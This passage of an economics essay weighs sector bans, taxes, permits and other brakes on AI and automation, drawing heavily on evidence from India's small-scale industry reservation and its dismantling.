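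Lehr and Restrepo's clearest advice about particular industries is to end protection gradually. In 1990 Colombia began a trade reform that cut its effective tariffs by 37.5 percent in two years. They calculate that under the best policy, tariffs would still have been at a quarter of their original level ten years later. Such a rapid cut would have made sense only if workers had left the protected industries at about 20 percent a year, but they left at about 3 percent. By the same reasoning, a government that has protected an industry for decades should probably not remove the protection all at once.

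Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, assume that today's routine workers can no longer change occupations, the strictest assumption about mobility, while young people still choose which skills to learn. The best policy is then to tax robots until the current routine workers retire. If the youngest of them are 25 and retire at 65, the tax could last up to 40 years. The tax raises the pay of routine workers relative to others, because robots replace routine workers and assist the rest. According to a summary on VoxEU, this transition might need a policy even though earlier ones did not. In many past changes, older workers kept their jobs and their children adapted, but automation may move too quickly for that.

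Two papers look at later stages of automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) starts from the fact that workers are also customers. A firm that lays people off keeps all the savings, while the lost spending hurts every firm. Each firm therefore gains by automating regardless of what its rivals do, and no voluntary agreement to hold back would last. This supports compulsory measures over voluntary pledges, although the basic model assumes that wages are fixed and ignores spending by the owners of capital. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), a tax on AI becomes worthwhile once office and professional workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs. That condition does not identify which industry should delay automation.

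### Harm that is uncertain and hard to undo

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) present the one theory that directly supports limits on particular sectors, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology may turn out to be very harmful, and society finds out only over time. If the harm appears, some sectors that adopted the technology can't go back. Their example is chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that students were learning less. The possible harms they list also include disinformation and mass unemployment.

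A sector should adopt the technology when the extra output outweighs the expected loss from being stuck with it. Every year without a disaster makes a disaster less likely, so the safest sectors should adopt first and the riskiest last. Firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the harm. They may also adopt in the wrong order, because the most harmful use can be the most profitable. A social media company, for example, might make money from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy.

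In their illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, after 20 years on average. It would cause damage of one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that had adopted the technology could not switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. If the new technology improves at 2.6 percent a year and the old one at 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves at 3.8 percent, adoption should take almost 60.

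In the model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, but only if the potential damage is larger than the output. Damage grows with the technology's power, so a faster-improving technology can do more harm. Delaying adoption also sacrifices less when growth is high, because most of the benefits lie far in the future. When the potential damage is smaller than the output, faster improvement calls for faster adoption.

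Under the formula, at the lower growth rate, the safest sector should adopt after about 18 years and the riskiest after about 43. These waits are long partly because the illustration assumes the new technology starts out no better than the old one. AI already does some tasks better or more cheaply than people, so adoption for those tasks could start sooner.

A government could produce this order with a separate tax for each sector. In one of the paper's examples, firms bear all the damage in the safest sector but less than half of it in the riskiest. When the risk is 20 percent and the technology improves at the lower rate, the formula gives no tax in the safest sector, a tax of about a fifth of output where the damage would be twice the output, and a tax of about 99 percent in the riskiest sector, which amounts to a ban.

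A uniform tax can delay adoption, but it can't change the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman show that if officials can't set a tax for each sector, a simpler rule still improves on doing nothing. The rule lets firms in low-risk sectors adopt freely and forbids the technology in high-risk sectors until a set date, when the risk should be lower. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although the term usually means a supervised trial. India's "defer" class would work similarly if each deferral had an end date.

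This theory supports limiting automation to protect jobs only to the extent that the job losses are hard to reverse. An insurer that replaces its claims clerks could hire clerks again if the software failed, at least for a few years. A profession that stops training beginners would take much longer to rebuild. The theory therefore favours limits where skills take years to learn and would disappear without practice, but gives little support to limits whose only purpose is to keep people in jobs that almost anyone could learn quickly.

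The model also requires officials to know roughly how much harm the technology could do in each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman think it is reasonable to assume that officials have some of this knowledge, and point out that the European Union's AI Act already sorts uses by risk. They also assume that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. They recognise that this may be wrong, and that early use might teach people how to use the technology safely. If so, a pilot in a few places, like Utah's for acne prescriptions, may be better than keeping AI out of a sector entirely.

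## The case against sector bans, and the alternatives

The Expert Committee on Small Enterprises was much less confident than Acemoglu and Lensman about what officials know, and thought Indian officials knew far too little to choose which products to reserve. It also argued that a reserved list protects inefficient producers along with efficient ones, that firms avoid growing if they would lose protection, and that consumers pay for it. Several economists agreed with the Committee, but defenders of sector brakes have a reply to each argument.

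### What officials would need to know

Rakesh Mohan helped design the 1991 reforms that ended most industrial licensing. In *The Road to the 1991 Industrial Policy Reforms and Beyond* (2018), he writes that the officials behind the list assumed that simple, labour-intensive methods were enough for most consumer goods, and that a small workshop could make each item as cheaply as a large factory. If they were right, keeping large factories out would create jobs at no cost.

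To reserve a product sensibly, officials had to know all the ways of making it, and whether the best one for a country with plenty of labour needed less machinery than the ceiling allowed. The Committee found no evidence that anyone had checked this. It thought nobody could gather the information, even with "an all-seeing computerised super-machine", because factory owners keep changing their methods in small ways.

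Choosing whole industries is no easier. In Korea's 1971 industrial census, about 59 percent of people in small firms worked in industries where small firms employed less than half the workforce, according to a study by Little, Mazumdar and Page that the Committee cites. Reserving only the industries that small firms dominated would have missed most small-firm workers.

The investment ceiling had a similar weakness. Tyabji explains that officials wanted one simple limit that junior staff could apply, even though the best factory size varied widely between industries. In weaving, officials could measure a firm's size by counting its looms, but no such measure worked across hundreds of different products.

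Officials sometimes had to decide on individual machines. Mohan, who worked on a government review of the textile industry in the late 1980s, reports that a weaving mill needed the textile commissioner's permission to replace an ageing loom. The rule was meant to protect handloom weavers' jobs. Mills invested little, and much of the industry was "aged or deceased" by the end of the decade.

A defender of sector brakes can answer that firms choose the wrong technique too. The Committee had argued that cheap credit led large Indian firms to buy too many machines. On this view, officials only have to make fewer mistakes than firms do. Safety rules also require less knowledge than job protection. Legislators who want to keep unsupervised software out of psychotherapy need to know that it could harm patients, but not the cheapest way to treat them. That is a good defence of the therapy laws, but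 it doesn't help much with a brake meant to protect jobs, because officials then have to predict which technique will employ more people, and at what cost.

### Protection for good and bad producers alike

The Committee said the fundamental difficulty with reservation was that it ignored how efficient a factory was or could become. Employing as many people as possible per rupee of machinery is not a sensible goal in itself. A government could pay people to dig holes and fill them in again, and the country would be no richer. Tendulkar and Bhavani (1997), in *Policy on Modern Small Scale Industries*, judged India's support for small industry a "government failure" and thought its paternalism had made small firms dependent.

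The Committee uses Guhathakurta's 1993 study of metal manufacturing to show what happened inside a protected industry. The industry had one market leader and about half a dozen other large firms, which produced under Carry On Business licences. No new firm of their size could enter, so they had long waiting lists and charged high prices. Many small workshops also competed fiercely with one another, paid very low wages and sometimes used child labour.

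The large firms could not add capacity, so they bought better equipment. In the registered factories, capital per factory grew by 5.7 percent a year while total employment fell by 1.4 percent a year. A cap intended to save jobs may have encouraged large firms to replace workers with machines, although some of those jobs might have disappeared anyway.

Critics argue that officials know too little to choose which products to reserve. If so, officials probably also know too little to choose the best firms, and protecting every small firm may be the fairest rule they can run. The Committee preferred help that small firms in any industry could use. The firms with the most potential would gain the most from it, and officials would not have to pick them. Under reservation, competition among the small workshops could also drive out the worst of them, but the ceiling left the best ones little room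 to expand.

### A penalty for growing

A small factory that outgrew the ceiling could no longer expand its output of reserved products. Guhathakurta found that even the few workshops that had grown to medium size were slow to buy machinery, because doing so would take them over the ceiling. Tendulkar and Bhavani call the result a "syndrome of remaining small and inefficient".

The economist Arvind Panagariya made the same complaint about support for small firms in general. His 2014 newspaper column *MSMEs* (India's official term for micro, small and medium enterprises) cites research showing that in 2010-11, manufacturers with fewer than 20 workers employed 73 percent of India's manufacturing workers but made only 12 percent of the output. Output per worker was therefore about 20 times as high in the larger firms. The reserved list was down to about 20 items by then, so it can't explain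 a gap that size by itself.

Officials had seen the problem by 1975, when, according to Tyabji, the Development Commissioner for small industry wanted to limit concessions to 10 or 15 years and deplored firms that chose to stay small forever. The Expert Committee proposed a gentler way out, letting firms that crossed its recommended higher ceiling keep a tax concession for three more years.

So a defender can argue for reducing benefits gradually as firms grow, instead of abolishing protection. Technique restrictions avoid the problem altogether, because the same rule applies to a firm as it grows.

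Panagariya's own work also lets the defender reply that the reserved list may not have been what kept Indian firms small. From March 2000, a large factory could make products still on the list if it exported at least half its output. But several years later, in VoxEU's *What India must do to modernise*, Panagariya reported that large labour-intensive factories had hardly appeared. He mainly blamed labour laws that made it almost impossible for a firm with 100 or more employees to dismiss anyone, but also costly power and poor transport. It seems more likely that the list and the labour laws both kept firms small, and that lifting one restriction achieved little while the other remained.

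### Who pays: the soap example

The Expert Committee used washing soap to illustrate the cost to consumers. Buyers want soap mainly for cleaning, but some will pay extra for a smooth lather, a fragrance or better packaging. Without restrictions, firms would sell plain soap cheaply to poor households and a range of finer soaps to people who could afford them. But the investment ceiling limited small factories to the equipment for plain soap.

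Once the government reserves soap for small factories, those factories make most of the soap, and nearly all of theirs is plain. The large factories, which have the machinery for finer soap, can't expand, so they try to earn more on each bar. They exaggerate their soap's extra qualities, aim at rich customers and spend heavily on advertising. The difference between cheap and expensive soap grows. Poor families can no longer afford a slightly better soap, and rich families pay more for theirs.

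The small factories also lose, because they compete only with each other in plain soap and so never learn to make anything better. The Committee thought this was how other countries had overtaken India in foreign markets for diesel engines, garment finishing, consumer electronics and leather goods. Later evidence fits part of this account. Pahurkar (2025), in *Removing Small-Scale Reservations And Quality Upgradation*, found that incumbents, mainly the large and productive ones, made better products after dereservation.

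Reservation could also make incomes less equal. The Committee pointed out that the owners of protected factories were often richer than the customers who paid for their protection.

Some economists had argued that plain soap helps the poor because it is cheap and because making it employs more people. The Committee answered that if plain soap is cheaper, poor families will buy it anyway, and that a country that holds on to old methods keeps its wages low. It conceded that cheap credit might make the large firms' finer soap cheaper than it should be, but its remedies were to fix lending and perhaps to tax luxuries moderately.

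A better defence of a ban is that each of the many buyers pays a little more for soap, while a worker who loses a job may lose years of earnings. This is a good reason to help the worker, but raising the price of soap is an indirect way to do it, and much of the extra money goes to factory owners.

The therapy laws could affect poorer patients in a similar way. Someone in Illinois who can't afford a therapist may turn to a general-purpose chatbot instead of software designed for therapy. But consumers need more protection in therapy than in soap, because anyone can tell whether soap cleans, while a person in distress may not recognise bad therapy.

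### How slowly firms learn

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, emphasises how long firms take to learn a new technology. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart 2026), his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, describes how American factories adopted electricity. The transition began in the 1890s and lasted until the 1940s, with electricity overtaking steam only around 1920. Steam-powered factories had one large engine that drove the machines through belts, and electric power brought its largest gains only after owners learned to reorganise production around it. They hesitated to abandon plants they knew how to run for something that was, at first, only slightly better. Rinehart expects the gains from AI to depend on similar learning.

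If he is right, limits on AI may be unnecessary, because firms will adopt it slowly anyway. A ban could also reduce output after it ends. If firms in a sector need ten years to learn to use AI well, and can learn only by using it, a five-year ban delays the full gains until year 15. In *Gains, Frictions, and Skill Equalization*, earlier testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, Rinehart (2025) recommends relying first on existing law. He also favours a narrow federal override of state AI laws, pilot programmes and supervised trials.

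The research Rinehart reviews also shows how hard it is to predict what AI will do to a task. Becker, Rush, Barnes and Rein gave 16 experienced software developers 246 tasks and let them use AI tools from early 2025 on some of them. Economists and machine-learning experts predicted that the tools would cut the time by nearly 40 percent, but the developers took 19 percent longer when they could use them.

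Predictions also go out of date. In a 2023 trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, GPT-4 helped law students work faster but improved the quality of their legal analysis only modestly and inconsistently. In April 2026 Schwarcz and colleagues published a trial of newer tools, which raised productivity by 50 to 130 percent in five of six legal tasks and improved quality in at least four. An official who had decided in 2023 how far to let AI into legal work would have relied on evidence that was out of date within three years.

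A category like "AI in schools" can also be too broad. Bastani and colleagues found that high-school students who practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 did 17 percent worse once it was taken away than students who had never had it. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided the harm. A ban on AI in mathematics lessons would have stopped both versions, much as reservation treated every kind of soap alike.

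A defender of sector bans can object that AI may spread faster than electricity did, because a firm can often start using software without rebuilding anything. Rinehart himself notes that ChatGPT gained nearly 100 million users within about two months, and he leaves open whether firms can add AI to the way they already work. The mathematics trial also supports the defender's case, since it shows that AI can weaken skills. If firms do adopt AI slowly, a short delay does little harm at first, although it also protects few jobs.

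### Slowing or cushioning the change without a ban

Governments can slow a technology, or help the people it displaces, without banning it. Officials may not be inclined to choose these methods. Mohan thinks Indian administrators preferred physical controls because they were trained to exercise control and found taxes too indirect. The table compares a ban with four alternatives.

| Measure | What officials must know | Who pays | How it ends |
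|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Which uses to stop in each sector | Customers, and firms that would have adopted | Officials or legislators must repeal it |
| Temporary tax on automation | Roughly how much too fast firms are automating, and which purchases count as automation | Firms that automate, and their customers | The rate falls on a published schedule |
| Time-limited permit | Whether a trial has met its targets | Applicants, and customers who have to wait | It expires on a set date unless officials renew it |
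| Safety standard | Which harms matter and how to test for them | Firms, through the cost of complying | It need not end, but it needs revising |
| Aid to displaced workers | Who has lost work, and perhaps why | Taxpayers | The budget or the entitlement runs out |

#### A temporary tax

Officials who set a tax on automation don't have to decide which firms should automate. Suppose three firms each pay a worker $100,000 a year for a job that software could do. The software would cost the first firm $95,000, the second $70,000 and the third $30,000. A 10 percent tax on the software raises these costs to $104,500, $77,000 and $33,000. The first firm keeps its worker, while the other two automate and pay $10,000 in tax between them.

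A ban saves all three jobs, but the firms give up $105,000 a year in savings, or $35,000 per job. The tax saves one job, and the firms give up only $5,000 in savings. To also save the third firm's worker, the tax would have to exceed 233 percent, which is close to a ban in practice. A moderate tax therefore suits a government that wants to slow automation a little, as most of the economic models recommend, but not one that wants to keep a particular occupation intact.

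The main difficulty is deciding what to tax, because the same program may replace one clerk and help another do more. Governments might do better to start by removing the tax breaks that already favour automation. In *Acceleration is not a strategy*, Roa Powell and Carsten Jung (2026) of the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, similarly propose redesigning taxes and subsidies to reward firms for making workers more productive instead of replacing them. They suggest that governments should later consider taxing income from capital more heavily.

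#### A time-limited permit

A permit lets a firm use a technology in a restricted sector for a fixed period, usually under supervision. Utah's prescription pilots work roughly this way. Officials don't have to predict the result, because the firm has to produce evidence as it goes.

But permits can accumulate, as they did in India. Mohan writes that before 1991, an investor in a new industrial project first needed approval in principle, then separate clearances to import machinery, work with a foreign partner or raise money on the capital market, then yearly licences for imported materials, and finally an industrial licence. He argues that such systems favour established firms and make entry expensive. An AI permit could do the same if only large companies could afford the trials.

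A government that wants to slow AI only temporarily should put an expiry date on the restriction, so that the technology becomes legal unless officials extend the ban. If the expiry date is on a firm's permit instead, the restriction returns unless officials renew the permit. Tendulkar and Bhavani similarly wanted India's concessions to small firms to have strictly enforced time limits.

#### A safety standard

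A standard sets the result a product must achieve, or the tests it must pass, and usually lets the firm choose how. It can slow adoption while firms prepare, but any protection of jobs is incidental, because firms are free to replace any worker with software that passes the tests.

Complying with regulations may be hardest for small firms. The Expert Committee cites an earlier official committee's finding that a small Indian factory dealt with about 20 government departments and 50 inspectors. Large firms could give the paperwork to specialist staff.

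Powell and Jung see clear standards partly as a way to speed up valuable uses of AI. They argue that hospitals, schools and newsrooms hold back because nobody knows who would be liable for mistakes. They also suggest that governments consider requiring independent audits of high-risk products. An audit requirement would suit a regulator worried about unsafe therapy software better than one worried about therapists' incomes.

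#### Help for the people displaced

Aid to workers who lose their jobs does not restrict the technology, and it spreads the cost among taxpayers. But New York's experience with layoff notices suggests that officials will struggle to establish whether AI caused a job loss. They can avoid this problem by helping everyone who loses a job, though that costs more.

The Expert Committee considered phasing out the reserved list but recommended abolishing it at once, with 5 billion rupees a year in support for five years. Officials would identify the products and places likely to suffer, probably starting from 68 items that made up more than 80 percent of reserved production by value. The money would help finance cheap loans and investment so that small factories could expand, modernise and train staff. The plan had a clear end, but the aid went to firms, so workers whose factories closed would have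 received little from it.

Powell and Jung focus more on workers. They recommend serious retraining and support for people moving into growing fields such as care, mental health and green industry. They also suggest that governments buy stakes in AI companies and pass some of the returns to the citizens most at risk of displacement. Buying stakes would also spare officials from predicting which part of the AI industry will make the profits. But Powell and Jung cite evidence that people would rather keep their jobs than receive money to replace lost wages, which may help explain why unions ask for bans.

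Governments can also influence AI through what they buy. Powell and Jung want public bodies to pay for results, such as fewer hospital admissions, instead of software licences. They found that 85 percent of AI applications aim at general process improvements and only 15 percent at specific problems in particular sectors. Officials still have to decide which problems matter, so the Expert Committee's argument about knowledge applies here too. To address this, Powell and Jung would place engineers in schools, hospitals and local councils to find out what staff need before the government spends heavily. If officials still choose badly, the government loses its money, but other firms can still try something else.

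## Did reservation protect jobs?

Reservation seems to have protected some jobs in small, old factories while preventing a larger number of registered factory jobs elsewhere. Most of the evidence comes from the years when the government dismantled the policy. The evidence is good on jobs in registered factories, weaker on jobs in unregistered workshops, and thin on what happened to individual workers.

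### Evidence from the years of protection

Before dereservation was under way, economists could only compare protected producers with unprotected ones. Katrak (1999), in *Small-scale enterprise policy in developing countries*, found that reservation increased the number of small units making each item. Units that made mainly reserved items had installed more capacity than other small units but produced no more, so more of their machinery stood idle. Reservation also did not reduce closures of small units.

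The likely explanation is that protection drew in more producers than the market could keep busy. Katrak concluded that the policy may have done little to raise employment in small units while limiting it in large ones. But officials may have reserved industries that already differed from the others, and a comparison of this kind can't fully separate those differences from the policy's effect.

Mohan pointed out that manufacturing employment grew more slowly after the government greatly expanded the list in 1978, as Martin and colleagues note in a 2014 draft of their study. The timing alone is weak evidence of the policy's effect, because much else affected Indian industry in those years.

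### How the main study works

The published study by Martin and colleagues covers registered factories from 2000 to 2007. The Annual Survey of Industries had covered these factories for decades, but officials had only recently released the codes that let researchers track each factory from year to year. The employment estimates use about 299,000 yearly records from 130,000 factories. The government removed 774 products from the reserved list in those years, beginning with 15 in 2001 and ending with 253 in 2007, according to the study's online appendix.

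The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change among factories that a policy affected with the change among those it did not. For example, if factories making a product that left the list in 2004 grew from an average of 40 workers to 42 (5 percent) while other factories grew from 40 to 43 (7.5 percent), dereservation would have reduced employment by about 2.5 percent, even though the affected factories grew.

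Martin and colleagues make this comparison for all products and years at once with the equation

yᵢₜ = β × Deresᵢₜ + αᵢ + αₜ + ωᵢₜ

Here i stands for a factory and t for a year. The outcome y is the logarithm of the number of employees, or of another quantity such as pay. Deres is 0 while the factory's product is on the reserved list and 1 from the year it comes off. The constant αᵢ for each factory removes lasting differences between factories, such as a good location. The constant αₜ for each year removes anything that affected all factories alike, such as a boom. ω is the variation left unexplained. The effect of dereservation is β, and because y is a logarithm, a β of 0.05 means a rise of about 5 percent.

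A second version of the equation estimates β separately for incumbents, which made the product while it was reserved, and entrants, which began only afterwards. Factories that move into a new product may be growing anyway, so this version also allows factories that first switched products in different years to follow different paths.

### Small incumbents shrank and larger factories grew

On average, dereservation had almost no effect on employment per factory. The estimate is a fall of 0.4 percent, with a margin of error from a fall of about 2 percent to a rise of about 1 percent. Employment rose in some kinds of factory and fell in others, as the estimates by Martin and colleagues in the table show. Figures in brackets are too close to zero to rule out chance.

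| Factories | Change in employment (%) | Change in average pay (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All affected factories | (−0.4) | 1.3 |
| Incumbents | −2.1 | (0.1) |
| Entrants | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| Incumbents under the investment ceiling | −5.6 | (−0.9) |
| Incumbents over the ceiling | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Entrants under the ceiling | (1.6) | 9.3 |
| Entrants over the ceiling | 13.7 | (3.3) |

Incumbents under the ceiling, the factories that reservation was meant to help, cut employment by nearly 6 percent. That is little more than one job at the typical small factory making reserved products, which had 23 workers. The oldest and smallest factories shrank the most.

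The large incumbents hired once they were free of the cap in their Carry On Business licences. Factories that had been just under the ceiling, with machinery worth 9 to 10 million rupees, increased their investment more than any other group of incumbents, and their employment also grew strongly. This is good evidence that the ceiling had held them back.

The pay figures are the total wage bill divided by the number of employees, so they rise if a factory pays the same people more or if it hires more skilled people. Martin and colleagues say they can't tell which happened among entrants.

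### Why jobs per product rose so much more than jobs per factory

Martin and colleagues get a very different result when they count workers by product instead of by factory. Employment in making a product rose by about 50 percent after the product left the reserved list, and the number of factories making it rose by nearly 15 percent.

The two results are compatible because they cover different sets of factories. The factory estimate follows only factories observed both before and after dereservation, so it leaves out jobs in factories that opened later. It also covers small factories poorly, because the survey includes large factories every year but only samples the small ones. Of the factories that made a reserved product, 64 percent appear often enough to be included in the factory estimate. The product estimate includes every factory in the survey, even those that appear only once, and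 scales up the small ones to represent those the survey missed.

Switching between products can also change an industry's measured employment. Martin and colleagues divide a factory's workers among its products by each product's share of revenue. If a factory with 500 workers starts to earn a fifth of its revenue from bolts, measured employment in the bolt industry rises by 100, even if the factory has hired nobody.

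An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. Ten small factories with 20 workers each make all the bolts in a region. A larger factory nearby employs 500 people making other things. After dereservation, the small factories lose 2 percent of their workers, leaving 196. The larger factory starts making bolts, which soon provide a fifth of its revenue, and its workforce grows by 7.7 percent to about 538.

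| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers counted as making bolts | 200 | 304 | 52% |
| Workers in all eleven factories | 700 | 734 | 5% |

The bolt industry has gained 104 workers, but only 34 of them hold new jobs. The other 70 used to make something else in the same factory. If the comparison group includes the products they used to make, the 50 percent estimate is probably too high as well, because dereservation would have reduced employment in that group. So the product estimate shows that larger producers had been waiting to enter the industry, but it is a poor measure of how many jobs reservation had prevented.

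### Jobs in the districts

To find the net effect, Martin and colleagues compare 339 Indian districts. They measure each district's exposure as the share of its registered factory workers in 2000 who were making products that left the list by 2007. The government set the list for the whole country, so conditions in any one district are unlikely to have decided which products came off. Because the shares are from 2000, a district's exposure does not depend on how its factories responded.

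Employment grew by an estimated 0.785 log points more in a district where every factory worker had been making such products than in one where none had. In the average district, 7.6 percent of workers had been making them, which implies a rise of about 6 percent in registered factory jobs between 2000 and 2007 (0.785 × 0.076 = 0.060). The range of uncertainty is about 2 to 10 percent.

In a district with 10,000 factory workers and average exposure, 760 were making products that later left the list. The estimate implies about 600 extra jobs. That is a large response, and workers switching products within a factory can't explain it, because the district totals count everyone in the factory. The totals also reflect jobs lost at factories that closed.

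Two other estimates also suggest that dereservation raised employment. In their appendix, Martin and colleagues group factories into 124 industries, with dereservation reaching a fifth of each industry on average. One method gives an 11 percent rise in the average industry's employment, and another, which uses yearly changes, implies about 5 percent. The district figure was 7 percent in the 2014 draft, which used a higher estimate of average exposure. The draft also reported faster wage growth in exposed districts, but in the published version that effect is too small to distinguish from chance.

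### Could something else explain the result?

A committee advised the government on which products to dereserve first, and some of its choices reflected recent changes in the products. If it had picked products whose factories were already hiring, the comparison would overstate dereservation's effect on jobs by including growth that would have happened anyway.

Martin and colleagues found that growth in a product's employment did not predict its removal from the list. They also ran a placebo test 100 times, each time giving randomly chosen products false removal dates and estimating the effect on employment. The estimated effect was not significant in 96 of the runs, and the other four were split evenly between gains and losses. The real estimate was well above almost all the placebo estimates.

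The estimated job losses at incumbents are less certain than the job gains at entrants. When Martin and colleagues allow for a steady trend in the years around dereservation, the incumbents' loss shrinks from 2.1 to about 1.5 percent and could be due to chance. When they allow each factory its own trend, the loss grows to 3.4 percent. The entrants' gain stays between about 5 and 8 percent in all versions. The estimated loss for small incumbents is larger and less likely to be due to chance than the loss for all incumbents, but the paper reports it without these trends.

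The estimates may also understate the losses. The factory estimates leave out records of closed factories, so they miss jobs lost when factories shut. The study also ends in 2007, the year when the most products lost protection. Nearly 4,500 incumbents made one type of fire-clay brick that left the list that year, and one year is a short time to see them shrink. The higher ceiling of 2006 would also have loosened the limit before many products came off the list.

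Entrants raise a different problem because each factory chooses whether to enter. Factories that changed their main product grew their workforce by about 6 percent, whether or not the new product had ever been reserved. Martin and colleagues allow for this and still find that entrants grew by an additional 7 to 8 percent. But a firm might enter a newly opened market because it already planned to expand, and controlling for product switching would not fully remove the effect of those plans. *Cooperatives, Competition, and Compensation* (Lal 2023) leaves entrants out of its main estimates for this reason.

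#### Jobs that moved from elsewhere

A district could gain jobs by drawing them from neighbouring districts, in which case India as a whole would gain less than the district figures imply. Martin and colleagues find that employment grew more slowly in districts whose neighbours were more exposed, though the estimate is imprecise and could be due to chance. Taken at face value, it implies that if a district and its neighbours all had average exposure, the district's employment gain would be (0.785 − 0.462) × 0.076, or about 2.5 percent, instead of 6 percent.

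The jobs could also have come from the unorganised sector. Martin and colleagues compared surveys of its workshops from 2000 and 2005 and found no statistically significant change in employment. They suggest that, if anything, workers moved from workshops into registered factories. That might be good for workers, since registered factories usually pay more and offer more benefits.

The finding of no significant change in workshop employment does not rule out a fall. The estimate is −0.608, almost as large as the gain in registered factories, with a wide margin of error. At average exposure, it would mean a fall of about 4.5 percent, which would outweigh the 6 percent rise in registered factories because small workshops employ most of India's manufacturing workers. The true figure could equally be zero, in which case total employment rose. The evidence that reservation reduced registered factory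 jobs is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it reduced manufacturing jobs overall.

### What newer methods and later studies show

Economists have learned since 2017 that the standard method can mislead when a reform arrives in stages, because it sometimes compares factories going through the reform with factories that have already been through it. Suppose entrants to a market that opened in 2002 are still hiring in 2006 because of the reform. Compared with them, a factory whose product leaves the list in 2006 seems to do worse than it really does.

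The danger is smaller here than in many studies because about 70 percent of the factories in the data never made a reserved product and could serve as a comparison throughout. Pahurkar and Soundararajan (2026), in *When Protection Ends*, studied the same reform with four newer estimators that avoid the faulty comparisons, and all four gave results similar to those of the older method. The paper measured the quality, price and variety of goods, so its results are reassuring about the method but don't directly confirm the employment figures.

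Rahees (2025), in *From Protection to Competition*, applied one of the newer methods to jobs, using the same survey from 2001 to 2020. He studied factories with machinery worth up to 100 million rupees, ten times the old ceiling. Their sales and output rose after dereservation, but the effects on employment and wages were close to zero. The abstract says that employment grew, but the paper's estimates don't support this. The near-zero employment estimate matches what Martin and colleagues found for the average factory. It doesn't show the effect on total jobs, because Rahees left out the largest factories, and larger factories did much of the hiring.

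Rahees also reports that incumbents employed about 5 percent fewer people than similar factories, except for those that exported, which employed about 4 percent more. This comparison uses data from after 2008, when almost all the products had left the list. It doesn't track incumbents through the change, so it is weaker evidence that they shrank than the earlier study is.

### Did labour law hold back the large employers?

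If reservation was preventing jobs, many large employers should have appeared once it ended. Panagariya thought they mostly hadn't. In 2014 he wrote that small, low-productivity firms still dominated clothing manufacture and that Bangladesh and Vietnam had overtaken India as clothing exporters. He again blamed the laws on dismissing workers, along with those on closing firms.

The limits on dismissal applied to firms with 100 or more employees. An owner with 95 workers who hired 20 more for a large order might have to keep paying them for years after the work ran out. The owner may instead buy a machine, bring in temporary staff through a contractor, or turn the order down, so a rule meant to protect existing jobs can discourage new ones. The rule also covered many medium-sized firms. Panagariya cites research by Rana Hasan and Nidhi Kapoor showing that half of the firms officially classed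 as medium-sized had more than 128 workers in 2010-11.

Later figures fit his account. According to Rahees, the number of large factories making products that had once been reserved rose from 385 in 2001 to 1,412 in 2020. But the total number of large factories rose about as fast, so the share making such products only went from about 12 percent to 11 percent. It reached 17 percent in 2008 but dropped abruptly the next year, perhaps because of a change in the data. The 2018-19 Economic Survey's *Nourishing Dwarfs to become Giants* reports that in 2016-17 small firms made up about 85 percent of firms in organised manufacturing but provided only 23 percent of the jobs. The proportions were similar in 2010-11, so the end of reservation had not quickly changed the structure of Indian industry.

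Rahees gives the same explanation for why output grew but employment did not in his sample. He adds that cheaper imported machinery after India opened to trade encouraged firms to expand by adding equipment, and that many firms turned to contract workers, whom they could dismiss more easily. The evidence on contract workers is mixed. Pahurkar and Soundararajan found that regular employees' share of the wage bill rose in large factories after dereservation and fell in small ones. Large factories also paid higher wages, which suggests they were hiring more skilled permanent staff.

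Martin and colleagues found that the job gains came from Indian states whose labour laws did not favour employers, as classified by an earlier study. This is hard to reconcile with Panagariya's view, because if labour law was the main obstacle, jobs should have grown most in the states that favoured employers. Martin and colleagues infer that reservation had been a tighter constraint in states that favoured workers, but they don't test why.

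Even so, the 6 percent estimate measures only what happened when the government ended reservation and left the labour laws in place. It can't show how many jobs firms would have added if the government had ended both, and Panagariya may well be right that they would have added more.

### What happened to the workers

None of these studies follows the workers who left the shrinking factories. The Annual Survey of Industries records how many people a factory employs and what it pays them, but not who they are or where they go. Its data therefore can't distinguish a worker who moved to a better job from one who never worked again.

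In the closest study of the question, Lal compared worker cooperatives, which their employees own and run, with ordinary firms of similar size in the same industries and states. Most of these cooperatives did artisanal work or light manufacturing, such as weaving and brickmaking. Lal found that after dereservation, revenue fell by almost a quarter at cooperatives that had made reserved goods but did not change significantly at comparable ordinary firms. One reason may be that the cooperatives were slower to start making products the reform did not affect.

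The number of workers below supervisor level in the cooperatives fell by 13.5 percent, but the average pay of those who stayed did not fall. The number of supervisors did not change, but their average pay fell by 20 percent. Members elect the supervisors, so the remaining members may have insisted that supervisors share the cost.

Lal can't tell whether the workers who left were members or hired workers. Members may have protected themselves at the expense of hired workers, or some members may have left for better jobs that dereservation had opened up. Supplier cooperatives, which buy crops or milk from the farmers who own them, kept their revenue but employed fewer contract workers and spent less on workers' welfare. In both kinds of cooperative, the people with the least say in decisions may have borne much of the adjustment.

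The jobs that disappeared were often poorly paid. Panagariya reports that workers in firms with fewer than 20 employees earned an average of 1,581 rupees a week in 2011-12, about a third above the poverty line for a family of five. Workers in larger manufacturing firms earned more than twice the poverty line. A worker who moved from a shrinking workshop to a new, larger factory would probably have gained. But the factory might have been too far away, or its managers might have preferred someone younger or better trained, and the district figures don't show who got the new jobs.

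Supporters of reservation can fairly say that it did what it was meant to do for the small factories it already protected. When it ended, those factories shrank and some of their workers had to leave. Critics can answer that the policy was supposed to create jobs in a country short of them, and that registered factories employed more people without it. These views are compatible, because protecting workers in some factories excluded people who would have found work in others, though they could not have known which ones.

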